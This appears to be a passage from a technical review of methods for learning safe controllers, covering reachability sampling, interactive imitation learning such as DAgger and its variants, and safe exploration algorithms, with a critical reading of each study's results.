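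A high overlap score can hide serious errors at the edge of the set. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several learned reachability methods on a problem with 40 state variables. The method with the highest overlap score, 0.983, produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices and no boundary on nine. Those slices occupy so little of the full space that the errors barely affected the score.

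### The filter on a real car

Dallas and colleagues then installed a learned filter in a custom car with electronic steering and a motor at each wheel. A driver tried to race around the oval while the filter corrected the commands. It changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians and cut the torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres as the car entered turns. Speed fell from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns. Following a curve with a 12-metre radius at the higher speed would require about 15 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the filter had to act before the turn.

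The car stayed on the track throughout. In one turn the driver steered too little, and when the driver's commands were later simulated without the filter, the car crossed the outer edge. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per decision. The test shows that a filter trained this way can work on a real car, but not that the sampling rule mattered, because the car was never run with a filter trained on uniform samples.

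### Other ways to find useful states

Known dynamics can also be used to generate forward paths. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, start from random states and simulate forward with the actions that the current network rates best, plus a little noise. They compared this with uniform sampling and with a rule that favours states where the network violates the reachability equation most, using the same total number of samples for each method. The table gives the average overlap, over three seeds, between the states each network labelled safe and those its controller actually kept safe.

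| Problem | Uniform | Largest equation error | Forward paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone, 2D | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit, 3D | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Small racing car, 7D | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Quadrotor, 13D | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Publisher–subscriber system, 40D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The error-based rule was worse than uniform sampling on three problems, and much worse on the car. The network is inconsistent where the equation error is large, but those states may be far from any that affect safety. The forward paths helped most in 40 dimensions, where uniform samples are seldom useful.

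They helped little on the car, whose high-speed equations include division by the speed and by its square. Park and Tu suspect that small numerical errors grew and sent the simulated paths to the wrong states. A method that used a planner to supply approximate values for training reached 0.96 on this problem, but took almost three times as long to train. Backward paths also require integrating a car's equations, so they could have similar errors.

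Lee and colleagues find the edge without using the dynamics. They take one state that the current network labels safe and one it labels unsafe, then repeatedly halve the line between them to locate where the network's output changes sign. For their two largest problems, 42% of the starting states came from this search, 28% from recently visited states and 30% from uniform sampling. The search is simpler than solving Pontryagin's conditions, but it finds the edge of the set the network labels safe, which may be wrong. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of the search. On their smallest problem, a drone, they used no boundary samples and still got the best overlap of the four methods tested, 0.996.

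### Replaying the examples a filter gets wrong

An older approach uses the current error to choose among states the machine has already visited. *Data-Efficient Control Barrier Function Refinement* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a handmade barrier function that covers only part of the safe set, and trains a network to correct it. After each run, the network trains on examples drawn from all the data so far, each with probability proportional to its current loss. The loss is high if the barrier function labels an unsafe state safe or a safe state unsafe.

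Prioritised sampling changes the training objective as well as the order of the examples. If e is the error on an example, sampling in proportion to |e| multiplies the gradient of |e| by |e|, which gives the gradient of e²/2. Training on absolute errors with prioritised sampling therefore acts like training on squared errors with uniform sampling, apart from a scale factor, and large errors shrink faster.

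Dai and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on a wheeled robot avoiding a square obstacle and on a two-link arm working near a wall. In both, prioritised sampling expanded the safe set faster than uniform replay but ended with the same result. Each round also added one new run, so faster learning meant fewer runs. But they fixed the random seeds and did not report repeated trials, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The rule can also replay only near-misses that have already occurred.

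*Adaptive Constraint Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods in Constrained Optimization* (Müller, Dimitrieski and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that keeps a list of recently violated constraints and draws each training constraint either from that list or from the full set. Drawing from the full set ensures that training never permanently ignores a constraint. In simulation, the method clearly outperformed uniform sampling when learning a barrier function for a simple car.

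### Mixing extreme and ordinary states

Samples near the edge can also train the controller itself. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) plan a car's path past obstacles. Around each point on the path, they calculate a region from which the car can reach the next region despite disturbances. They train a network to steer toward the centre of the next region. At each time step, they train on 60 states near the edge of the region and 40 spread uniformly through it. States near the edge are farthest from the planned path, so they are the hardest to bring back to it.

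The controller avoided every obstacle and reached its target in all 1,000 simulated runs for each of three starting regions. It also did so when Xu and colleagues enlarged one starting region by up to 30%. But they did not train a controller on uniform samples alone, and such a controller might also have passed every test. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.3%.

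A network trained only on states near the edge could be badly wrong elsewhere, and all three groups that sampled near the edge also included other states. These other states made up 40% of the samples for Dallas and colleagues and for Xu and colleagues, and 58% of the starting states in the two largest problems of Lee and colleagues. None reported testing what share of other states works best.

No sampling rule can prove that the resulting safe set is correct. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) shows how to obtain guaranteed inner and outer limits on a related set, the states from which a disturbance can force the system into a target with a given probability. The proof requires a bound on the equation error throughout the region, which neither a low training loss nor the largest error among the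 samples provides. Gim, Yang and Kim completed such a proof for a problem with one state variable, but they only tested the networks for problems with up to ten.

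## Asking experts for demonstrations in uncertain states

An engineer who clones a controller from demonstrations may have no equations for calculating the edge of its safe set. The controller learns only from an expert's actions, so the engineer has to choose the situations in which the expert acts next. Ordinary demonstrations leave out situations caused by the controller's own mistakes. To record those, the engineer can let the controller run and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. The engineer can then use an uncertainty score to limit how often the expert has to help.

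### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

*DAgger* (dataset aggregation), the method of Ross and colleagues, works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and the expert gives the right action for every state it visits.
3. Engineers add these states and actions to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole set.
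4. After the last round, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert may also control the machine for some steps, because a poor first policy would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better one never visits.

Cloning can add a cost of up to T²ε over T steps. DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T with u, the largest increase in future cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, which happens with average probability ε, and then it adds at most u, so the total added cost is at most uTε. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 2, this is 0.2, compared with up to 10 for cloning. However, ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner visits, where matching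 the expert's action may be harder than in the states that the expert visits.

The size of u depends on whether the expert can recover. If a car brakes slightly late 150 metres from an obstacle, the expert can brake a little harder and u is small. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s and is 57 metres from the obstacle, a delay of a tenth of a second makes the collision unavoidable, so u is as large as the cost of a crash. In the worst case u is of order T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

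Plain DAgger is also hard on the expert, who has to label every state while the learner drives into bad ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) adds that people find it hard to demonstrate naturally when control switches at random, because the machine often does not respond to them.

### Asking only when novelty or risk is high

Later variants let the expert take over completely for a while, and differ in what triggers the handover. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes several. In HG-DAgger, a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. SafeDAgger predicts how far the robot's action would differ from the person's. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several policies and uses the spread of their actions to measure how unfamiliar a state is.

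Hoque and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity is not enough. A robot may have seen many examples of placing a ring over a peg and still fail, because the movement tolerates so little error. Their method therefore asks for help if either of two scores is high. *Novelty* is the variance of the actions that an ensemble of policies proposes. *Risk* is

Risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s)),

where Q estimates the probability, discounted for delay, that the robot will reach its goal from state s. An engineer sets a target rate, such as 1% of steps, and the method places each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The person returns control once the robot would act similarly and the risk is below its median.

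In a simulated task, a robot arm had to grasp a ring and thread it over a peg. All methods started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then ran for 10,000 steps. The table shows how many actions the person supplied per successful training episode, and how often the robot later succeeded by itself. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions.

| Method | Human actions per episode | Successes in 100 trials |
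|---|---|---|
| Cloning with extra demonstrations | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger did best, but it also collected the most human data. The person controlled about 42% of the steps in its successful episodes, compared with 17% in HG-DAgger's. Cloning received extra demonstrations to match the average across the interactive methods, which was probably less data than ThriftyDAgger received. The amount of data does not fully explain the results, since the version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty used far more human actions than HG-DAgger and succeeded less often. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10 and cloning in none, though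 the difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be chance.

"Risk" here means the risk of not finishing the task. For a car, an engineer would have to train Q to predict collisions, and that training would need examples of collisions or near-misses.

### Filtering and collecting driving data

Cui and colleagues tested their method, UAIL, in a driving simulator. It estimates uncertainty with *dropout*. The network processes the same camera image 20 times, with a different random selection of its own parts switched off each time. The uncertainty score rises when the 20 outputs disagree and when their distribution changes sharply from one moment to the next. A human driver takes over if the sum of the scores over a short window exceeds a threshold.

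The study started with a small set of recordings and added the same amount of data in each of five ways. Two methods selected data from existing recordings, one at random and the other by highest uncertainty. The other three each used two hours of new driving from 12 volunteers. In one, the network took control at random 40% of the time. In another, the simulator added random noise to the car's heading. In the third, UAIL determined when the driver took over. All new driving took place in the first town, and the networks were tested on unfamiliar roads in the second.

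| Data added | Success, first town | Success, second town | Km per infraction, first town | Km per infraction, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 24% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Random recordings | 52% | 34% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Most uncertain recordings | 68% | 51% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| New driving, random switching | 58% | 44% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| New driving, random noise | 73% | 51% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
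| New driving, UAIL | 74% | 61% | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Choosing existing recordings by uncertainty clearly beat choosing them at random. It also beat training on all of them, which gave success rates of 55% and 40%. For collecting new driving data, UAIL did much better than random switching, but only one percentage point better than random noise in the first town and ten points better in the second.

The infraction results are weaker. UAIL's network committed fewer infractions per kilometre than the other two networks trained on new driving, but slightly more than the one trained on uncertain old recordings. Even the best network committed more than one infraction per kilometre in both towns. Cui and colleagues also warn that a network can look safer on this measure because it has not learned to turn. They do not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs.

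Data collection itself was safer with UAIL, which had an infraction rate of 13.8%, compared with 20.1% for random switching and 19.5% for random noise. This is the study's most direct safety benefit, because the driver often took over before the network's mistake led to an infraction. A rate of 13.8% would still be far too high on a real road.

### Recovery demonstrations for a large robot model

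*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) applies the idea to a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model, π₀-FAST, produces actions as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces words. A separate predictor, INSIGHT, uses the token probabilities to predict whether the robot needs help.

The experiment used ten simulated manipulation tasks. Karli and Fitzgerald collected new data for five tasks on which the model often failed. They let the model attempt each task, found the first moment at which INSIGHT triggered a request for help, reset the simulator to that state and recorded an expert finishing the task from there. For the control, they recorded the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the usual starting positions. They then retrained the model on the old and new data together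 and tested each version in 500 runs.

| Training data | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Old data + ordinary demonstrations | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| Old data + first uncertain state | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Old data + every uncertain state | 68.4% | 48.4% | 88.4% |
| First uncertain state only, no old data | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |

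Demonstrations from uncertain states raised success by more than 12 points, while the same number of ordinary demonstrations had almost no effect. This comparison is a stronger control than those in many studies of targeted collection because it rules out the possibility that any new data for the weak tasks would have helped as much.

Asking at every uncertain state required more demonstrations than asking only at the first, but did no better. Karli and Fitzgerald suggest that the first uncertain state may be where the robot begins to go wrong, so a demonstration from there also covers the rest of the task. The comparison is inconclusive, though. Karli and Fitzgerald list results at 20 points during training for the first-state model but at only four for the every-state model, which was ahead at the last two points the models share (68.4% against 55.4%, then 67.6% against 63.4%).

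### How much of the gain is real

The published success rates come from each model's best *checkpoint*, the saved version that scored highest in the test. This favours the model with more checkpoints, and the model trained on uncertain states had 20 while the one trained on ordinary demonstrations had seven. At the seven training steps with results for both, success averaged 64.8% for uncertain states and 57.1% for ordinary demonstrations. That is a gain of about eight percentage points, compared with 12 between the best checkpoints, although the gain at the final checkpoint was also 12 points (69.4% against 57.4%).

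A second version of INSIGHT, trained on data closer to the test tasks, allows a fairer comparison because the two sides had similar numbers of checkpoints (20 and 18). The success rate was 70.8% with demonstrations from uncertain states and 61.6% with the alternative, and the whole gain came from the five tasks with new data. In the main comparison, about a third of the extra successes came from tasks with no new data. Some of those were probably due to a checkpoint that performed well by chance.

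The gain also depended on which dataset statistics were used to rescale the robot's positions and actions before training. The main results used statistics recomputed for the enlarged dataset. With the old statistics, demonstrations from uncertain states reached 61.6% and ordinary demonstrations 60.6%, a difference well within chance. Karli and Fitzgerald believe the old scale kept the model close to its earlier behaviour and limited what it could learn from the new data.

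The study matched the number of demonstrations but not their length. A demonstration that begins halfway through a task is usually shorter, so the expert probably supplied fewer actions in the uncertain-state condition, which makes the gain more impressive. But the count leaves out the time the robot spent running before it became uncertain.

Resetting a simulator to a chosen state takes almost no effort, but with a real car the expert would have to take over while the car is moving, as the person did in ThriftyDAgger. The study also measured only task success, and Karli and Fitzgerald list safety violations among the things future tests should measure.

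It is hard to credit the uncertainty score because a control is missing. Demonstrations from uncertain states differ from ordinary ones both because they start in states that the robot reached by itself and because INSIGHT chose the moment. Stopping the robot at random moments would separate these effects. Di Palo and Johns (2020) ran this comparison in *SAFARI* on three simulated manipulation tasks. Their robot predicted where its policy would lead and asked for help when those future states looked unfamiliar. They repeated collection, training and testing with more than seven random seeds and counted how often each method won.

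| Task | Wins against ordinary demonstrations | Wins against random stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 88% | 80% |
| Stacking two cubes | 83% | 73% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 75% | 63% |

Stopping the robot when it was uncertain won more often than stopping it at random on every task, but by a smaller margin than it beat ordinary demonstrations. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the robot act before the expert does. With so few seeds, though, a 63% win rate could mean five wins and three losses. In a test on a real arm, success rose from 15 of 25 trials with ordinary demonstrations to 20 of 25 when the robot had requested 40 of its 50 demonstrations, but this test did not include random stopping.

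### Forgetting after targeted training

The last row of the *RECALL* table shows the risk of training only on targeted data. When Karli and Fitzgerald trained the model further on the new demonstrations alone, success fell to 28.4% at the best checkpoint and to 2.6% by 5,000 training steps. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data overwrites what a network learned before.

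Besides forgetting the other tasks, the model got worse at the five tasks in the new demonstrations, where success fell from 32% to 0.4%. This is probably because those demonstrations began partway through a task, so they seldom showed how to start. Similarly, a driving controller retrained only on emergency stops might stop well but no longer pull away or keep its lane.

*Replay*, which mixes old data into the new training, prevented the collapse. Replaying only part of the old data, the demonstrations of the ten test tasks, gave 68.6% success, which is not significantly below the 72.4% for full replay. Replaying only demonstrations of the five weak tasks gave 63.2%, and success on the other five fell to 83.6%. The replayed data therefore have to cover every behaviour the robot should keep.

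Karli and Fitzgerald also tried to prevent forgetting without using old data. Training with much smaller steps gave 62.8%. Penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier behaviour gave 61.4%. Both methods preserved the old skills but added few new ones.

### When passive cloning is enough

Asking an expert during the robot's runs is expensive, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that it is sometimes unnecessary. Their main result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the set Π of policies under consideration includes the expert's. Training must maximise the probability of the expert's recorded actions, which is known as *log loss*. If R is the largest possible total reward in a run and n is the number of expert runs, then with probability 1 − δ the cloned policy loses at most

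8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

compared with the expert. For a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 1,400 expert runs limit the loss to a tenth of R, regardless of how many steps a run has.

This is consistent with the T²ε bound. The older analysis treats each step separately, while Foster and colleagues consider the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Until their first disagreement, both pass through the same states. The probability is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, and expert recordings are enough to estimate it. The learner does as well as the expert in a run without disagreement, and worse by at most R in a run with one. For a given error rate per step, errors compound as badly as before, but n long runs reduce that rate about T times more than the older analysis assumed.

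Foster and colleagues also prove that in some very simple problems, no method can improve on the rate T/n, even if it can query the expert at will and mistakes are easy to correct. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's loss did not grow with the length of the run. The learner used the same type of network as the expert, so its set of possible policies included the expert's.

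That assumption often fails in practice. Human demonstrators also vary, and the error may then fall only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. *RECALL*'s model was trained with log loss, yet ordinary demonstrations barely improved it. Interaction can also help if one part of the expert's behaviour is very hard to copy but its consequences are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem like this where DAgger needs a few runs and cloning needs arbitrarily many.

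### The price of a label

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, challenge the way of counting. Foster and colleagues charge for whole runs, although an interactive method need not have the expert label all of one. Li and Zhang's method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one visited state at random, asks the expert about that state alone and updates the policy. After N labels, its loss is at most of order

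μT log|Π|/N,

where μ, like u in DAgger's guarantee, is the most that one wrong action can cost. If a label from the interactive expert costs C times as much as a recorded action, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. If a run can earn 100 and a mistake costs at most 5, an interactive label may cost up to about 20 times as much.

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated walking and running tasks. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of them, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. But each label required a separate run of the learner, and the cost formula omits those runs. On a real machine, they take time and can end in a crash. A second version starts from recorded demonstrations, which avoids the clumsiest early runs.

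As with DAgger, the advantage disappears in emergencies, where μ approaches R, even if both kinds of label cost the same.

A different objection is that the argument of Foster and colleagues gives no useful limit when actions are continuous. A network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, so nearly every run contains a disagreement. Simchowitz and colleagues describe errors that grow exponentially in this setting and attribute them to feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. The simulated walker also had continuous actions and showed no such growth, so the worst case is not typical. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to add noise while the expert is in control, which does not require the expert to wait for the learner's mistakes. A similar rule nearly matched UAIL's success rate in the first town.

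Finally, Foster and colleagues describe a problem in which both cloning and DAgger do badly. Seeing the expert act in one particular state would be enough to identify its policy, but the expert never goes there, and nothing in DAgger leads the learner there. A method that deliberately steers to that state learns the task from a few runs. An uncertainty gate would not find the state either, because it can only react to states that the learner reaches. If ordinary driving almost never leads to an emergency, the controller will almost never request a demonstration of one, so someone has to create the emergency on purpose.

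## Exploring dangerous states without causing failures

Creating an emergency on purpose is risky when the controller drives a real machine. An engineer wants recordings of hard braking close to an obstacle because the model is unreliable there, but for the same reason cannot rely on it to predict whether the car will stop. *Safe exploration* methods start from a policy known to be safe and try only behaviour that is safe under every model consistent with the data. As new data rule out some of those models, more behaviour meets this condition.

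### Growing a safe region step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to find the shortest gap at which a car travelling at 30 m/s can begin full braking and still stop. The answer is 56 metres, but the engineer does not know this. Each test measures the margin g, the distance left when the car has stopped. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a common rule for deciding which tests are allowed next. With a required margin of zero, a new state s is certified safe if some state s′ that is already in the safe region satisfies

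l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ 0.

Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible margin at s′, and the *Lipschitz constant* L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance between states.

A first test from 100 metres leaves a margin of 44 metres. If measurement error puts the lowest plausible value at 42 and the engineer assumes L = 2, this test certifies every gap down to 79 metres. A test from 79 metres certifies gaps down to 68.5, and the next one down to about 63. The steps keep shrinking as the certified gap approaches 58 metres. The car never hits the obstacle, but measurement error keeps the tests from covering the last two metres before the true edge.

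The result depends heavily on L. With the true value, L = 1, the first test would have certified gaps down to 58 metres. If L had been underestimated at 0.5, that test would have certified gaps down to 16 metres, and the next test could have destroyed the car.

The safety proof is a short induction. The starting states are safe by assumption, and the rule adds only states whose margin cannot be negative if the bounds are correct. All the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case the machine never enters an unsafe state.

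*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to its safe set only if a moving machine can safely reach it from the current set and return. The method tracks a pessimistic set of states that are safe even for the least favourable plausible values, and an optimistic set of states that could still turn out to be safe.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study where this process ends. Data collected only inside the safe region improve the model, which enlarges the region, until neither can improve further. Yang and colleagues prove that the region can grow beyond what the current model allows only if data from inside it also reduce uncertainty outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. If grip could change arbitrarily from one speed to the next, tests at 20 m/s could not be used to predict grip at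 21 m/s. On classic control tasks, their algorithm reached this end point within a few rounds without violating a constraint.

### ActSafe's two phases

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole policies instead of single states. A policy π counts as safe if its expected total cost over an episode, J(π), is at most a budget d. For example, each collision might have a cost of 1. The learned model gives a prediction and an epistemic standard deviation σ for every state and action. Dynamics are plausible if they stay within βσ of the prediction everywhere, where β sets the width of the range.

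ActSafe is pessimistic about cost. It calculates P(π), the highest expected cost of the policy under any plausible dynamics. In the theoretical version, a new policy π joins the safe set if some member π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. This has the same form as the rule for single states.

In the first phase, ActSafe runs whichever safe policy has the largest total σ along its predicted path. It calculates this total optimistically, using the plausible dynamics that make it largest. After a fixed number of episodes, the second phase maximises reward within the safe set. The first phase is necessary because pursuing reward alone may never lead the machine to the data that would enlarge the set. For example, a car that always brakes early may reach its destination reliably but never learn that it could brake later.

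The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, and so change only gradually with the state and action.
- The noise is Gaussian.
- At least one policy is known to be safe at the start.
- The dynamics are smooth in the sense of a known Gaussian-process kernel, with a bound on their complexity.

With probability at least 1 − δ, ActSafe then keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. After enough exploration, its policy is nearly as good as the best one it can reach through a given number of safe expansions. This can take many episodes. The bound on the number required grows at least as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

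Like the regret bounds for linear systems, the guarantee limits only an average. The main benchmark allowed an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others would pass.

### ActSafe against other explorers

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian-process models on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared it with OPAX, which explores where the model is uncertain without any safety constraint, and with a version of ActSafe that relied on the model's average prediction. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration, while both alternatives violated the constraints, but its final reward was lower than theirs.

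For robots that learn from camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They approximated the worst case by adding λσ to the cost, where λ is a tuned hyperparameter. On simulated navigation tasks, this version violated constraints much less than three earlier methods, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. However, every method collected its first 200,000 steps of data, only 4% of the training steps, without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. On a real car, those steps could include the worst crashes.

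Directed exploration helped most clearly when rewards were rare. On a version of the cart task that gives a reward only when the pole is up and the cart is centred, random actions and pure reward-seeking both failed to produce a useful policy. A method that added an uncertainty bonus to the reward succeeded, and ActSafe did even better.

The safety constraint even helped ActSafe. OPAX had not learned the dynamics well enough for this task after a million steps of exploration, but succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute ActSafe's advantage to its smaller search space, because it did not explore unsafe states that the task did not need.

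### Falling back on a known policy

ActSafe ignores reward during its first phase, so the machine may perform very badly while it explores. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid a separate phase with a method called SOOPER. It lets the learned policy act as long as

(cost so far) + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

and otherwise hands control to a cautious policy that engineers supply in advance. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes action a now and the cautious policy takes over afterwards, and γᵗ discounts later costs. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 15, the learned policy may act if the discounted estimate is 8 but not if it is 12.

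The learned policy tries out riskier behaviour only in simulated runs of the world model, which end whenever this rule would hand over control. The safety proof requires a cautious policy that meets the budget under all dynamics that the initial knowledge allows. In simulated benchmarks, SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than the methods Wendl and colleagues compared it with.

### Testing each policy on sampled models

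No computer can search all the plausible dynamics for the worst case, so both ActSafe and SOOPER replace that search with a penalty for uncertainty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw M complete models of the dynamics, f¹ to fᴹ, and require

J(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every m.

With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe in all the samples is safe in that one too, so there is no need to identify it. The margin Δ covers the difference between that sample and the true dynamics. As data arrive, the method clips every sample to the range that remains plausible.

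Exploration is also a constraint, which requires the expected total uncertainty along the planned run to exceed a threshold. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this constraint, the machine simply does its task. If no safe policy meets it, exploration ends.

The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a known limit on how far the true dynamics differ from the initial model, and a starting policy that stays within the budget by a margin. Under these assumptions, every policy the method runs stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Under further smoothness conditions, exploration ends after finitely many episodes and produces a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach.

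The theorem can require a very large number of samples. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian-process experiments. For a 95% chance that at least one of 30 samples is close to the truth, each would need about a 9.5% chance of being close. That chance falls exponentially as the number of state variables rises, so 30 will often be far too few to satisfy the theorem. The researchers consider the required number a conservative worst case and found that far fewer samples worked in practice.

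In those experiments on the same two swing-up tasks, the method met its constraints in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model violated the constraints on both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration.

The main results used a faster sampling method that the theorem does not cover. The method that the theorem does cover also produced no violations in a separate comparison. A third variant, which drew new models after each update, slightly violated the cart's constraint. Its reported mean and standard deviation are what would result if one of five repetitions exceeded the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13.

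### The race car and the tyres

Vignola and colleagues then tested a version with five neural networks on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. They first recorded 25,000 steps (about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second) with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned over 75 more episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

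The car earned more reward than the starting policy while keeping its cost within the budget. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs. The comparison supports pessimism on a real machine, but it did not include random exploration or another rule for choosing informative runs.

The budget of 15 deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres, with cost measured as the kinetic energy lost in hitting them. The published curves are averages over three repetitions, so they can stay below the budget even when one repetition exceeds it. For example, costs of 40, 0 and 0 average about 13. The researchers state that the theorems do not apply to the neural-network version.

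### Exploring only where recovery is likely

A safety constraint does not determine which of the permitted unknowns are worth exploring. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this question for controllers that imitate an expert with the help of a world model. Their method, RECON, trains two policies with different rewards:

- main policy: E − 10U
- explorer: E + 10UG

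E measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's, U is ensemble disagreement, and G estimates recoverability. RECON calculates G by simulating the main policy for five steps from the end of the explorer's predicted run and checking whether the behaviour becomes expert-like again. In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer takes control for 15 bursts of ten steps, and the main policy controls the remaining steps. After training, only the main policy runs.

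The closest comparison is CMIL, which trains the same kind of main policy but also uses it to collect the data. The table shows average success rates over three random seeds for the six tasks with a success measure. In the delay tests, each action took effect one or two steps late.

| Simulated task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed actions | RECON, delayed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
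| U-shaped maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| Closing a faucet | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammering | 0% | 3% | 8% | 26% |

The gains on the point maze and the faucet are large, but most of the others are small. The rates are also noisy, since RECON closed the faucet more often with delayed actions than without them.

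Removing G shows why uncertainty alone is a poor guide. Chen and colleagues measured how much each step of real interaction reduced ensemble disagreement on a fixed set of situations that the main policy encounters. RECON reduced it most. The explorer without G actively sought disagreement, yet reduced it less efficiently than V-MAIL, which collects data by seeking the imitation reward alone. The explorer apparently found much of the disagreement in places that did not matter. Similarly, the simulated off-road vehicle's success rate fell when the controller received a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

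However, a recoverable excursion can still be unsafe. A car that scrapes a barrier and then drives on normally could score well on G, and the explorer's reward does not limit the damage along the way. For safe exploration, an engineer would need to add a constraint on the whole excursion, like the safe-return requirement in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*.

### What the guarantees rest on

All of these safety proofs require a *calibrated* model, meaning one whose stated range contains the true dynamics. The Gaussian-process versions derive this range from a bound on the complexity of the dynamics. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller*, acknowledge that engineers usually do not know this bound in advance and suggest finding it by trial and error. On a real car, an error in that search could cause a crash.

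If the tyres start to slide under hard braking, a bound that fits all the gentle stops may be wrong. The probability 1 − δ does not account for this error, because it applies only if the assumptions are true.

Neural networks lack even this conditional guarantee. Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement in world models can fall while the error grows. When that happens, a pessimistic cost based on disagreement will be too low in the unfamiliar situations where it is meant to protect the machine.

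A safe start can also hide danger in how the initial data was collected. ActSafe's camera-based tests began with unconstrained data collection. In their larger simulations, Vignola and colleagues used initial data from a policy that may have been unsafe. The race car is a better example to follow for real machines because its initial data came from a policy already known to be safe.

### When no safe route exists

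Gradual exploration may fail to reach some safe behaviour. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but any gradual change from one policy to the other goes through policies that hit the obstacle. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues therefore covers only policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies. If the car starts with policies that pass on the left and passing on the right is much better, the method might still discover the better policy from a sufficiently accurate model, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

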